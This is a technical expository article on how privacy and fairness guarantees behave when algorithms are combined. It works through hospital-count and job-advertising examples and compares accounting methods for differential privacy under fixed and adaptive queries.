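# Composition of formal guarantees in privacy, fairness and AI safety

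## What it means for a guarantee to survive composition

A formal guarantee is a mathematical statement about how an algorithm behaves on every possible input, such as a limit on how much its output can reveal about one person. Researchers usually prove one for a component, meaning a single algorithm, model or tool studied in isolation. Working systems contain many components. Composition is any way of combining them, and the theory of composition studies what the whole system guarantees, given what its components guarantee. The results differ sharply between privacy and fairness.

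Suppose a hospital publishes two counts from one patient database: how many patients have the sickle cell trait, and how many patients not named X have it. Each count covers many people, but anyone who subtracts one exact count from the other learns whether Mr. X has the trait, as Dwork and Roth (2014) point out in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*. Suppose the hospital instead adds enough random noise to each count to meet the privacy standard defined below with a loss of 0.1. Subtracting the noisy counts then gives the true difference, 0 or 1, plus noise of typical size 20, and the two releases together have a loss of at most 0.2. The protection is weaker than for one count alone, but the hospital knows how much weaker before it publishes.

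The fairness example comes from *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018). A jobs advertiser and a seller of household goods compete for a website's only advertising slot. Ana and Beth are equally qualified for the job, and the jobs advertiser bids for each of them with probability 0.5. The seller bids for Ana with probability 0.8 and for Beth with probability 0.2, which is fair for its own task because Ana buys far more household goods. The seller pays more, so it wins whenever both bid. Ana therefore sees the job advertisement with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and Beth sees it with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Beth is four times as likely to learn of the job, even though each advertiser behaved fairly.

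### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output. The definition compares two databases, x and x′, that differ in one person's record. A randomised algorithm M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

A smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so one person's record can make any output at most about 10.5% more likely.

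*Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017), whose 2006 conference version introduced the definition, gives two simple algorithms that satisfy it. One is an old survey technique for asking about embarrassing or illegal conduct, in which each respondent gives the true yes-or-no answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer with probability 1/4. A "yes" is then three times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no, so e^ε = 3 and ε is about 1.1. The other algorithm adds noise to a count before publishing it. The noise is drawn from the Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak at zero. One person changes the true count by at most 1, and noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4/ε is enough to mask that change. For ε = 0.1 the standard deviation is about 14, regardless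 of how many people are in the database.

The privacy loss of an output is the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities under the two databases. In the survey, this loss is 1.1 for one answer and −1.1 for the other. An ε-differentially private algorithm keeps the loss between −ε and ε for every output.

The definition excludes some harms. If a medical study links smoking to lung disease, anyone who knows that Alice smokes will conclude that she is at risk. They would conclude the same if Alice had stayed out of the study, so Dwork and colleagues do not count this as a loss of her privacy.

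The condition above is "pure" differential privacy. The most widely used variant, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues (2025), in *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy*, note that data holders usually choose δ far below 1/n, where n is the number of people in the database. This is because an algorithm that publishes one randomly chosen record in full satisfies the definition with δ = 1/n. For a database of 10,000 patients, δ = 0.0001 would allow an algorithm to publish one patient's entire record.

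These parameters matter in practice because the US Census Bureau used differential privacy for its 2020 census tables, and large technology companies have deployed it too. NIST, the US standards agency, considers the technology relatively mature but short on common standards. Its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) are meant to help organisations judge what vendors promise.

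### Individual fairness and two measures of distance

Individual fairness is the requirement that people who are similar for a task receive similar probabilities of each outcome. It needs a similarity metric D, which assigns to any two people u and v a number for how different they are for that task. A randomised classifier C gives each person a probability distribution over outcomes, and C is individually fair if, for every u and v,

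D(u, v) ≥ d(C(u), C(v)),

where d is a distance between distributions. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed this definition and considered two choices of d.

The more common choice is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes. For a yes-or-no decision, it is the difference between two people's chances of a yes. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart under D and a bank approves one with probability 0.7, it must approve the other with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8.

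The alternative is a ratio measure, defined as the logarithm of the largest factor by which the two probabilities of any outcome differ. The two measures can give very different results when the probabilities are small.

| First person's chance | Second person's chance | Total variation distance | Ratio measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.10 | 4.62 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | infinite |

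The 0.22 in the top row comes from the rejection probabilities, 0.5 and 0.4. A limit on the ratio measure always implies the same limit on total variation distance, but the table shows that the converse fails. In *Multiplicative Metric Fairness Under Composition*, Mossé (2023) calls the limit on total variation distance additive fairness and the limit on the ratio multiplicative fairness, and he applies the ratio only to the chance of acceptance. He objects that a lottery with small enough chances can satisfy additive fairness while giving one group of near-identical investors no chance.

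Privacy researchers rejected total variation distance for a similar reason. If an algorithm publishes each person's full record with probability 0.001, adding or removing one person moves the output distribution by a total variation distance of only 0.001, yet in a database of 10,000 people the algorithm exposes ten of them on average. Under the ratio measure the distance is infinite, because a person's record can never appear in the output if it was not in the database. This is also why δ has to be so small, because (ε, δ)-differential privacy with ε = 0 only limits total variation distance to δ.

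Individual fairness is only as good as its metric. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation could supply one, but concede that justifying access to it is among the most challenging parts of their framework. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, doubt that choosing a metric is any easier than the problem it is meant to solve, since the choice seems to require settling a hard question of fairness first. Work on composition mostly assumes that a metric exists for each task.

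### Group fairness

Group fairness needs no metric, which is much of its practical appeal. It asks for equality of some average outcome between groups, often among people with equal qualifications. Conditional parity covers many versions of the idea. It holds if, for any two groups a and a′ and any level of qualification z,

Pr[outcome | a, z] = Pr[outcome | a′, z].

Dwork and Ilvento give an example in which everyone has the same z but ability varies. Every member of group B is of medium ability and has a 0.75 chance of a positive decision. Half of group A is weaker, with a chance of 0.5, and the other half is stronger, with a chance of 1. Both groups average 0.75, so parity holds exactly, but only for the averages, and it guarantees nothing to any particular member of group A.

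### The common origin of the two definitions

The resemblance between differential privacy and individual fairness is deliberate. In their fairness paper, Dwork and colleagues show that differential privacy is a special case of individual fairness. If databases replace people, query answers replace decisions, and the distance between two databases is ε times the number of records in which they differ, then individual fairness under the ratio measure is exactly ε-differential privacy. Both definitions require similar inputs to give similar output distributions, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz condition.

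Both definitions also survive post-processing, which is further computation on an output without going back to the data or person behind it. Rounding a noisy count does not weaken its privacy guarantee. Likewise, if a platform fairly labels programmers as high, medium or low in skill, and an employer uses only the label to decide whom to invite to interview, the invitations are fair by the same metric.

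The hospital's guarantee held up much better than the advertisers' because all queries to one database share a single notion of distance, the number of records that differ, so the losses from separate queries are in the same units and can be added. Fairness has a separate metric for every task. Ana and Beth are far apart as buyers of household goods but identical as job candidates, and a difference in treatment that was legitimate for one task affected how they were treated in the other. Dwork and Ilvento, in a passage that Mossé quotes, warn that an increase in distance that is bounded for one task "may be catastrophically large for another". The 2011 paper had already hinted at this problem. It described its approach as "decidedly 'local'" and cited the economist H. Peyton Young's observation that no invisible hand turns just small-scale decisions into just large-scale outcomes.

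### Ways of combining components

Whether a guarantee survives depends on how the components connect as well as on the definition. Six kinds of combination recur in the literature and in practice:

- Independent repetition, in which several components run without regard to one another's outputs. Two hospitals with overlapping patients might each publish private statistics.
- An adaptive sequence, in which earlier outputs determine the next step. Private training of a machine learning model works this way, with thousands of queries to the same data.
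- AND and OR of decisions. A student can attend college only with both admission and financial aid (AND), and may need just one acceptance from several colleges (OR).
- Competition for one slot, as with Ana and Beth.
- Staged selection, in which each stage passes a cohort, the set of people selected together, on to the next. One candidate's success may use up another's place.
- Interacting agents, AI models that act through tools or messages over several steps, so that each one's output can change what the others do next.

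### Three possible results

A guarantee is closed under composition if the whole system has it at full strength whenever every component does. Multiplicative fairness is closed under OR composition, where one acceptance is enough. Mossé proved that if several colleges decide independently, and each keeps two applicants' chances of admission within a factor of 1.2 of each other, then the applicants' chances of getting into at least one college are also within a factor of 1.2.

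Graceful degradation means that the system's guarantee is weaker than its components' guarantees by an amount that can be computed from them. By the same theorem, multiplicative fairness degrades gracefully under AND: if admission chances stay within a factor of 1.2 and financial aid chances within a factor of 1.5, the chances of receiving both stay within a factor of 1.8. Privacy loss adds up in much the same way. Dwork and colleagues use "closure under composition" more loosely when they list it among the virtues of differential privacy. They mean that the combined output is still differentially private, but with a larger ε, which is graceful degradation in the stricter vocabulary.

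Sometimes no useful bound follows from the components' parameters. If both advertisers in the advertising example bid for both women with certainty, neither distinguishes between Ana and Beth. But if the website settles ties in favour of the seller for Ana and the jobs advertiser for Beth, only Beth sees the job ad, and auditing the advertisers would not reveal this. Conditional parity can fail even without such interference. If everyone in the example with groups A and B applies twice, the average chance of succeeding at least once is 0.9375 in group B but only 0.875 in group A, although the gap in each round is zero. The gap could be far larger with a different spread of chances inside the groups, and the parity guarantee contains no information about that spread.

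A bound can hold after composition and still be useless. Suppose several independent decisions are joined by OR, so that a person succeeds if any one of them is favorable. Under additive fairness, the gap between two people's chances of success is at most the sum of the gaps in the separate decisions. For a hundred decisions with permitted gaps of 0.01, that sum is 1. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the bound rules nothing out.

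Engineers want closure or graceful degradation because either property lets them build systems in modules. Chouldechova and Roth, summarising a 2018 workshop of about fifty experts, cite differential privacy, whose graceful degradation let people design and analyse complicated algorithms piece by piece. The two hospitals can each run an ε-differentially private algorithm without coordinating, and a patient of both still has a guarantee of 2ε. Mossé adds that different teams often train classifiers without communicating, so any guarantee for the whole system has to rest on choices that each team can make alone.

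Without such a bound, someone has to examine the assembled system, and do so again whenever a part changes. Ten components can form 1,013 different sets of two or more, even ignoring the order in which they run. Testing the parts first does not reliably narrow the search, because components that look unfair in isolation can still form a fair system, as Dwork and Ilvento found. In 2018, Chouldechova and Roth judged that the fairness definitions then in use "compose poorly", except in special cases such as a hiring pipeline where candidates must pass every stage. Mossé's theorem has since shown that fairness also composes well under AND and OR, provided that designers measure it by ratios.

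## Adding up privacy loss over a fixed set of releases

Suppose the hospital in the earlier example, which published two counts, now plans to publish 100 counts from the same patient database, all chosen in advance. It adds fresh Laplace noise with a standard deviation of about 14 to each count, which gives each one ε = 0.1. One patient may contribute to all 100. The hospital wants a single guarantee covering all the counts and will accept a failure allowance of δ = 10^-6. Methods for computing this total are called privacy accountants. Depending on which one the hospital uses, the total ε is between about 4.7 and 10, because some accountants are more precise than others. The published counts are the same in every case.

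### Basic composition

Take two databases x and x′ that differ in one patient's record, and any list of k published answers. The noise in each count is independent, so the probability of the whole list is the product of the probabilities of the separate answers. Write r1 for the ratio between the first answer's probabilities under x and x′, r2 for the second, and so on. Then

Pr[whole list | x] / Pr[whole list | x′] = r1 × r2 × … × rk ≤ e^ε1 × e^ε2 × … × e^εk = e^(ε1 + ε2 + … + εk).

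The losses therefore add up. Steinke (2022) calls this basic composition in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, and the proof requires only the multiplication above. Any failure allowances add up too. The hospital's total privacy loss is 100 × 0.1 = 10, which raises the factor e^ε from 1.105 for a single count to about 22,000.

The proof requires that noise be drawn independently for each release. If the hospital added the same noise value to both counts in the sickle cell example, each count alone would still have ε = 0.1, but subtracting one from the other would cancel the noise and reveal Mr. X's status exactly.

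If the hospital insists on δ = 0, no better proof can bring the total below 10. Steinke shows this with a patient whose record adds 1 to every count. If all 100 noise values are positive, every ratio equals e^0.1 and the product equals e^10. The chance of this is 2^-100, less than one in 10^30, but with δ = 0 the guarantee must still cover it. The sharper accounting methods all reach a smaller total by counting such rare outcomes toward δ.

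The same sums hold if the hospital picks later counts after seeing earlier answers, as long as it fixes each ε beforehand. Budgets that change along the way need more careful analysis.

### Post-processing

Post-processing adds nothing to the total, and the proof is short. Suppose an analyst applies a function g to the output of an (ε, δ)-differentially private algorithm M. The result lands in a set S exactly when M's output lands in T, the set of all outputs that g maps into S. Since T is itself a set of outputs, the original guarantee covers it:

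Pr[g(M(x)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ T] + δ = e^ε × Pr[g(M(x′)) ∈ S] + δ.

If g makes random choices of its own, the inequality holds for each possible choice and therefore on average.

The hospital can therefore replace negative counts with zero or make the subtotals agree with the totals. An attacker's computations are also post-processing, so the guarantee does not depend on the attacker's skill or resources. However, a computation that uses the records again is not exempt. If the hospital tried several ways of smoothing its noisy counts and kept the one closest to the true counts, that choice would be a new release and would need its own noise.

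### Parallel composition

The total is much smaller if the counts cover different people. Suppose the hospital publishes one count for each of 100 wards, and every patient is on exactly one ward. Adding or removing a patient changes the data behind only one count. In the product of ratios, 99 factors equal 1 and the other is at most e^0.1, so the whole batch has ε = 0.1. In general, the total for disjoint groups is the largest of the separate losses.

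The total privacy loss depends on how neighbouring databases are defined. If x and x′ may differ by replacing one record with another, the replacement can move a patient to another ward. Two factors then change, and the total is 0.2.

Each patient's group must also depend only on that patient's record. If the hospital ranked all patients by age and divided the list into 100 equal groups, one new patient could push others across the boundaries. Many counts would change, and the argument would fail.

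### Privacy loss as a random variable

When the counts do overlap, a total of 10 describes the worst possible set of outputs. To find out what usually happens, we can run M on x and compute the privacy loss of the output. This loss is random because the noise makes the output random. The loss is a logarithm, and logarithms turn products into sums, so the loss of the whole batch is the sum of the separate losses.

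The survey technique for embarrassing questions is the simplest case. At ε = 0.1, the respondent answers truthfully with probability 0.525 and falsely with probability 0.475. The privacy loss is +0.1 for a true answer and −0.1 for a false one. Over 100 such answers from one person, most of the positive and negative losses cancel, so the total has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 1. The total reaches its maximum of 10 only if all 100 answers are true, which has a probability of about 10^-28.

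Steinke shows that the privacy loss of every ε-differentially private release has an average of at most ε²/2 and a variance of at most ε². The average cannot be as high as ε, because every output would then have to be e^ε times as likely under x as under x′, and the probabilities under x would add up to more than 1. The total loss over k independent releases therefore has an average of at most kε²/2 and a standard deviation of at most ε√k. When ε is small and k is moderate, the standard deviation is much larger than the average, so a typical total grows roughly in proportion to √k.

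### Advanced composition

In 2010 Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan turned this observation into a theorem. For any δ′ > 0, k releases that are each ε-differentially private together satisfy (ε′, δ′)-differential privacy with

ε′ = ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

The square-root term is the standard deviation ε√k multiplied by √(2 ln(1/δ′)), enough standard deviations to make a larger total rarer than δ′. For δ′ = 10^-6 the multiplier is 5.26. The other term allows for the average, which keeps rising with every release. For the hospital,

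ε′ = 0.1 × √(200 × 13.82) + 10 × 0.105 = 5.26 + 1.05 = 6.31.

If each release also has a failure allowance δ of its own, the allowance for the batch is kδ + δ′.

At these settings, basic composition gives a smaller total than advanced composition for any batch of fewer than 35 releases. For 10,000 releases, the square-root term is 53 and the average term is 105, so the total is already growing more like k than √k. That total, 158, is far below the 1,000 given by basic composition, but it is still too large to give meaningful privacy protection.

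### Zero-concentrated privacy

Zero-concentrated differential privacy gives a lower total because it limits the whole tail of the loss distribution. A release with loss Z satisfies the definition with parameter ρ if, for every t ≥ 0, the average of e^(tZ) is at most e^(t(t+1)ρ). A normal distribution with mean ρ and variance 2ρ meets this limit exactly, so the loss of any release that satisfies the definition has a tail at most about as heavy as that distribution's.

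1. Convert each release to ρ. An ε-differentially private release has ρ of at most ε²/2, which is 0.005 for each of the hospital's counts.
2. Add the values of ρ. The batch has ρ = 0.5. Addition works because, for independent losses, the average of e^(tZ) for the sum is the product of the separate averages.
3. Convert back with ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)). This gives 0.5 + 5.26 = 5.76.

A more careful formula for the last step, which Steinke also proves, lowers the total to 5.22 without any change to the releases.

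A hospital can also start from a privacy budget and calculate how much noise it needs. Suppose it allows ε = 1 and δ = 10^-6 for all 100 counts together. Under basic composition, each count gets ε = 0.01 and needs noise with a standard deviation of 141. Under the three steps above, a standard deviation of about 76 is enough. For 10,000 counts under the same budget, the standard deviations are about 14,100 and 757.

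Better accounting cannot remove the √k. Steinke presents a theorem that for any (ε, δ)-differentially private algorithm answering a large number k of counting queries, some database makes the typical error per answer at least proportional to √k, up to the point where the answers are nearly useless. The proof corresponds to a realistic attack, in which someone who has a person's record uses its correlation with the published answers to infer whether that person was in the database.

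### The optimal bound

Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, found the lowest total privacy loss that holds for every batch of k releases with the same ε and δ. They showed that the survey technique is the worst case, because for any two neighbouring databases, post-processing a single survey answer can reproduce the output of any other ε-differentially private release. If the release also has a failure allowance δ, the worst case discloses the truth with probability δ and otherwise behaves like the survey. One hundred releases therefore reveal no more than 100 survey answers would.

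The hospital's total can therefore be found by counting true answers. The loss is 0.1 × (true answers − false answers), so it exceeds 4.77 only if at least 74 of the 100 answers are true. The chance of that is about nine in a million, but δ can be as low as 10^-6 because the definition of differential privacy counts only part of that probability. An output with loss Z above ε contributes a share 1 − e^(ε − Z) of its probability to δ. For exactly 74 true answers, Z is 4.8 and the share is under 3%. At ε = 4.77 the contributions add up to one in a million, so 4.77 is the optimal total for δ = 10^-6.

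The optimum is 24% below the 2010 formula in this example. Murtagh and Vadhan (2015), in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy*, found reductions of 30–40% in their own comparisons. They mainly studied releases with unequal parameters. The sum of 100 equal losses can take only 101 values, but if the losses all differ, it can take up to 2^100, one for each possible set of true answers. They proved that computing the optimum for unequal parameters is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula, something nobody knows how to do efficiently. This holds even if every δ is zero and the losses sum to a small constant.

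The obstacle is mild in practice because the same paper gives an efficient algorithm that approximates the optimum as closely as the user likes. A tool that uses this algorithm lets researchers divide a privacy budget among the statistics they want to publish.

Unequal parameters can also change the total. If the hospital released 50 counts at ε = 0.05 and the other 50 at ε = 0.15, the basic composition total would still be 10. The zero-concentrated total would rise from 5.76 to 6.50 because it depends on the squares of the losses.

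### Using the exact noise distribution

The 4.77 is optimal for someone who knows only that each release has ε = 0.1. The hospital knows more because it chose the noise. With Laplace noise, the loss is either +0.1 or −0.1 about 95% of the time and falls between them the other 5%. An accountant that tracks the full distribution of the loss can use this.

The distribution of a sum of independent random losses is the convolution of their distributions, which the fast Fourier transform computes efficiently. *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy* (Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz, 2021) uses this fact to build a privacy accountant. Such methods can get as close to the exact total as the user wants, but greater accuracy requires a finer grid of loss values, which takes longer to compute. A related technique, the saddle-point method, applies a bell-curve approximation to the rare large losses that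 determine δ. For the hospital's 100 Laplace counts, it gives a total of about 4.7.

The choice of noise matters more than this last refinement. If the hospital used Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with the same standard deviation, the total would be only 3.3. But the privacy loss from a count with Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so even a single count would not satisfy pure differential privacy.

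Gaussian privacy is the natural measure for such releases. A release has parameter μ if detecting one person's record is at least as hard as deciding whether a single draw came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on μ, both with standard deviation 1. Dong, Roth and Su, who introduced the measure in 2019, showed that k Gaussian releases, each with parameter μ, have a combined parameter of exactly μ√k. Each of the hospital's counts would have μ = 0.071, and the batch would have μ = 0.71.

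| Accounting method | Total ε for 100 releases | e^ε |
|---|---|---|
| Basic composition, δ = 0 | 10 | 22,000 |
| Advanced composition (2010 formula) | 6.31 | 550 |
| Zero-concentrated, simple conversion | 5.76 | 320 |
| Zero-concentrated, careful conversion | 5.22 | 185 |
| Optimal bound from ε alone | 4.77 | 118 |
| Full loss distribution, Laplace noise | 4.7 | 110 |
| Gaussian noise of the same size | 3.3 | 27 |

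### Choosing an accountant

Basic composition suits a batch of up to a few dozen releases, or a data holder who needs δ = 0. Zero-concentrated privacy is best for planning by hand, since it needs one number per release and handles unequal releases easily. If every release is a count or an average with Gaussian noise, the μ√k rule is easy to use and exact.

For other kinds of noise, Gaussian privacy is only an approximation. It improves as k grows, but must be used carefully when δ is small. Steinke points out that the standard error bound for the bell-curve approximation leaves an uncertainty in δ of order 1/√k, which for 100 releases is of order 0.1, far larger than a δ of 10^-6.

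Training a machine learning model calls for Rényi differential privacy. Each of the thousands of training steps usually processes a small random batch of records, and a person whose record is not in the batch loses no privacy at that step. If each record enters with probability p, a step with loss ε has an effective loss of ln(1 + p(e^ε − 1)), or roughly pε. With p = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, that is about 0.001. Rényi privacy can track the effect of random batches more closely than zero-concentrated privacy because it sets a separate limit on the average of e^(tZ) for each t, instead of fitting one formula to all of them. Abadi and colleagues used this idea in the first accountant for private deep learning, which they published in 2016 and called the "moments accountant". Steinke shows that, over T steps, converting to (ε, δ) along the way leaves a factor of log(T/δ) in the total, and converting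 only once at the end reduces this factor to √log(1/δ).

A numerical accountant normally gives the lowest valid total for a data holder to report as the final figure. It needs more information than the other methods, since someone has to identify the pair of neighbouring databases that is easiest to tell apart. Sarwate and colleagues warn that this pair can change with the number of releases. The usual solution is to run the calculation on two distributions that are at least as easy to tell apart as any real pair, which gives a slightly higher total.

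### Several guarantees at once

A single algorithm satisfies many (ε, δ) pairs, since a larger δ permits a smaller ε. A supplier might promise two of them together, such as (0.3, 0) and (0.15, 0.02). Composing each promise separately over repeated uses and then combining the two resulting guarantees gives a valid but loose bound on the total privacy loss.

Cadir, Najib and Shkel (2026), in *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints*, give the exact guarantee for releases that each keep two promises. In the worst case, such a release behaves like a survey answer whose ε is drawn at random. For the promises above, ε is 0.3 a quarter of the time and 0.15 otherwise. The guarantee for k releases is a weighted mixture of the guarantees for every possible split of the releases between these two values. In the paper's example, which uses these numbers, the older bounds are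 close to the exact answer for 3 releases but clearly looser for 20.

Cadir and colleagues have proved that the same construction works for two guarantees, and they conjecture that it works for any number. They acknowledge that Fourier methods can already get arbitrarily close to the exact total, but say their own method is easier to use and needs less computation. It would help most when a buyer knows a supplier's stated parameters but has no access to the noise distribution.

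### What the total leaves open

None of these calculations determines whether a total is acceptable. Practitioners still have to choose the parameters, which Sarwate and colleagues call arguably their most important challenge. One way to judge a total is to calculate how far the releases could shift an attacker's beliefs. If the attacker initially thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Mr. X has a rare condition, releases with a total of ε = 10 could raise that to 96%. At ε = 3.3, ignoring δ, the limit is below 3%.

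These are upper limits, and an actual attacker may learn much less. Kairouz and colleagues express ε and δ as limits on an attacker's two possible errors, which are false positives (concluding that someone is in the database when they are not) and false negatives (missing someone who is). In the Gaussian version of the hospital's batch, ε = 3.3 and δ = 10^-6. Based on those two values alone, an attacker who accepts a 1% false positive rate could detect at most 27% of the people who are present. The full Gaussian calculation, with μ = 0.71, lowers that limit to 5.3%. Sarwate and colleagues cite recent work in which designers chose the noise to meet a stated attack risk instead of a target ε, and obtained much more useful results.

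Even the 5.3% assumes an attacker who knows every other record in the database. In *Parallel Composition for Statistical Privacy*, Breutigam and Reischuk (2026) argue that this often overstates the threat, and they study an attacker who knows only the distribution the records came from. Their method splits the database at random into disjoint parts and answers each query from a different part, so the attacker does not know which answer depends on a given person. In their examples, this allows significantly more queries than differential privacy does for the same privacy parameters and loss of accuracy. However, the guarantee differs from that of differential privacy, and it fails if the attacker knows more than the designers assumed.

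The total can also be too low if the privacy accounting assumes a different algorithm from the one that was run. Sarwate and colleagues report that many programs for private training shuffle the records and work through them in order, while the privacy analysis assumes that each record enters each batch independently at random. The formal guarantee then applies to independent sampling and may not hold for the model trained with shuffling.

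Finally, the total covers only the releases that someone has included. The hospital can add up the privacy loss from its own 100 counts, but a patient's insurer, employer and pharmacy may publish statistics about the same condition. If those statistics are differentially private, their privacy losses add to the hospital's, as they did for the two hospitals with overlapping patients, but no single publisher has the figures to calculate the sum.

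## Keeping a privacy budget when later queries depend on earlier answers

The hospital in the previous section chose all 100 counts, and the ε of each, before it published anything. Researchers seldom work that way. Someone who finds a surprisingly high number of diabetes patients will want to break the number down by age, may want less noise the second time, and will stop once the pattern is clear. Only some of these choices invalidate the earlier totals.

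### Three freedoms for the analyst

An analyst may choose the next query after seeing earlier answers. Basic, advanced and optimal composition all still apply, as long as the hospital fixes the number of queries and the ε of each one beforehand.

In fully adaptive composition, the analyst may also choose how much of the budget each query spends. This includes choosing when to stop, because stopping amounts to spending nothing on later queries. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Privacy Odometers and Filters* that the existing theorems did not cover this case. The total spent depends on random answers, so nobody can state it in advance as a fixed number.

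Finally, the analyst may interleave questions to several interactive mechanisms, which is called concurrent composition. An interactive mechanism answers a series of questions while keeping a secret state, such as a noise value that it reuses. The sparse vector technique, for example, reports whether each of a long series of counts exceeds a threshold. Henzinger, Safavi and Vadhan (2024), in *Concurrent Composition for Differentially Private Continual Mechanisms*, note that the technique's privacy loss does not depend on the number of questions. Adding up a separate loss for each answer would give a total proportional to that number.

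A secret state can also be dangerous. In a toy example from the same paper, a mechanism publishes a random number between 1 and, say, a million, and then publishes the whole database if the next query equals that number. An analyst who reads the first answer before choosing the second query can get the database every time, while one who had to choose both queries in advance would get it one time in a million. Under concurrent composition, an analyst can also use one mechanism's answers to choose queries to another, so proving that each mechanism is private on its own is not enough to show that the combination is private.

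Vadhan and Wang proved in *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* (2021) that interleaving queries to several interactive mechanisms does not increase the total privacy loss under pure differential privacy. Lyu extended the result to (ε, δ)-differential privacy in *Composition Theorems for Interactive Differential Privacy* (2022), and later work covered the other common definitions. Haney and colleagues then showed that, with adaptive budgets, any rule that correctly enforces a budget for one-off queries also does so for interleaved interactive mechanisms.

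Henzinger and colleagues extended these theorems to databases that change while the analyst watches. The exception was parallel composition, the rule that privacy losses from disjoint groups of people do not accumulate. Suppose that each of many wards runs a mechanism that announces at the start, with probability δ, that it will publish its records in full. If Mr. X's ward is already fixed, his risk is δ. But if an attacker can influence which ward admits him after hearing the announcements, the attacker can wait for a ward that will publish, and with enough wards there will almost certainly be one. Parallel composition still holds for changing data under pure differential privacy, where δ = 0. For δ above zero, the paper gives a tight theorem that jointly limits the δ values of all the mechanisms.

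### Filters and odometers

A privacy filter is a rule that stops an interaction before its total loss exceeds a preset budget. A privacy odometer has no preset budget and reports a running upper limit on the loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, every reading is correct.

The simplest filter adds up the ε values. Suppose the hospital sets a budget of ε = 1 with δ = 0, and an analyst makes these requests:

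| Request | ε requested | Total if answered | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with diabetes | 0.2 | 0.2 | Answer |
| Diabetes patients over 60 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Answer |
| The same count with less noise | 0.4 | 0.8 | Answer |
| Diabetes patients over 60 on insulin | 0.3 | 1.1 | Halt |

At each step the analyst reads the previous answer and proposes a query with its ε. The filter adds that ε to the total before the hospital uses the data. If the sum is within the budget, the hospital computes and publishes the noisy answer. Otherwise the interaction ends, in this example with 0.2 of the budget unused. For every possible sequence of queries and answers, the privacy loss is at most the sum of the ε values in that sequence, and the filter keeps that sum at or below 1, so the total loss never exceeds 1. The running sum is also a valid odometer.

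The halt in the last row reveals nothing new, because it depends only on ε values that the analyst already knows. A stopping rule that depends on the data can leak information about it. Suppose the hospital refuses to answer whenever the true count is below five. If exactly five patients match a query and Mr. X is one of them, the hospital answers, but without him it would refuse. A refusal therefore reveals, without any noise, that the true count is below five, however much noise the hospital adds to the answers it does give.

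Stopping can invalidate the privacy accounting even when it depends only on published answers. Rogers and colleagues show that the advanced composition formula is not valid if the number of queries, k, is counted after the analyst has finished. When k is fixed in advance, the formula allows the loss to exceed its limit with probability δ. An analyst who can stop at any time may check after every answer and quit the first time the loss is unusually high. Over 1,000 answers, that gives 1,000 chances to exceed the limit.

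An odometer has to allow for all these chances. Rogers and colleagues proved that this unavoidably makes its bound larger, but only by a factor of at most about √(log log n) for a database of n people. The factor disappears when δ is far below 1/n, as it usually should be. A filter avoids it because the designer can tune the calculation to one budget. Their filter for advanced composition still has worse constants than the original theorem. To admit the hospital's 100 counts with ε = 0.1 each and δ = 10^-6, the filter needs a budget of about 8.7, while a batch fixed in advance needs 6.31.

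### When adaptivity costs nothing extra

Later filters removed this overhead by measuring privacy loss in different units. A filter is free if its budget limits the loss of the whole interaction just as it would for a fixed batch of queries. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets out which filters are free.

| What the filter tracks | Is the filter free? |
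|---|---|
| Sum of ε, for pure differential privacy | Yes |
| Sum of ρ, or of Rényi losses at one order | Yes |
| Sum of μ², for Gaussian privacy | Yes |
| Full loss distribution, Gaussian queries only | Yes |
| Full loss distribution, (ε, δ) queries and budget | No |

The hospital can therefore let analysts choose their own noise levels, track ρ, and still report the same total of 5.22 as for a fixed batch with the same total ρ. With Rényi privacy, it generally has to choose the order before the interaction starts, rather than pick the most favourable one afterwards.

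The failure in the last row was a surprise because the full loss distribution gives the most accurate totals for a fixed batch. In a small example of this failure, an analyst first receives a survey answer about Mr. X that is true with probability 3/4. The analyst can then request either another survey answer, true with probability 4/5, or a gamble that discloses the truth with probability 1/3 and otherwise reveals nothing. The budget is e^ε = 2 and δ = 0.5, which is far too lax for real use but keeps the arithmetic simple. The first query meets this budget exactly when followed by either the second survey answer or the gamble, so a filter that checks each path separately would permit both.

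Now suppose the analyst requests the survey answer after a first "yes" and the gamble after a first "no". The part of the probability that counts toward δ is then

(0.75 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.25 × 0.2) + (0.25 × 1/3) = 0.50 + 0.083 = 0.583.

Choosing the second query after seeing the first answer exceeds the budget, although no single path of queries does. A second survey answer is more useful for confirming a suspicion, while a gamble is more useful for overturning a first answer that contradicts it. An analyst who sees the first answer before choosing can therefore pick the more useful option each time.

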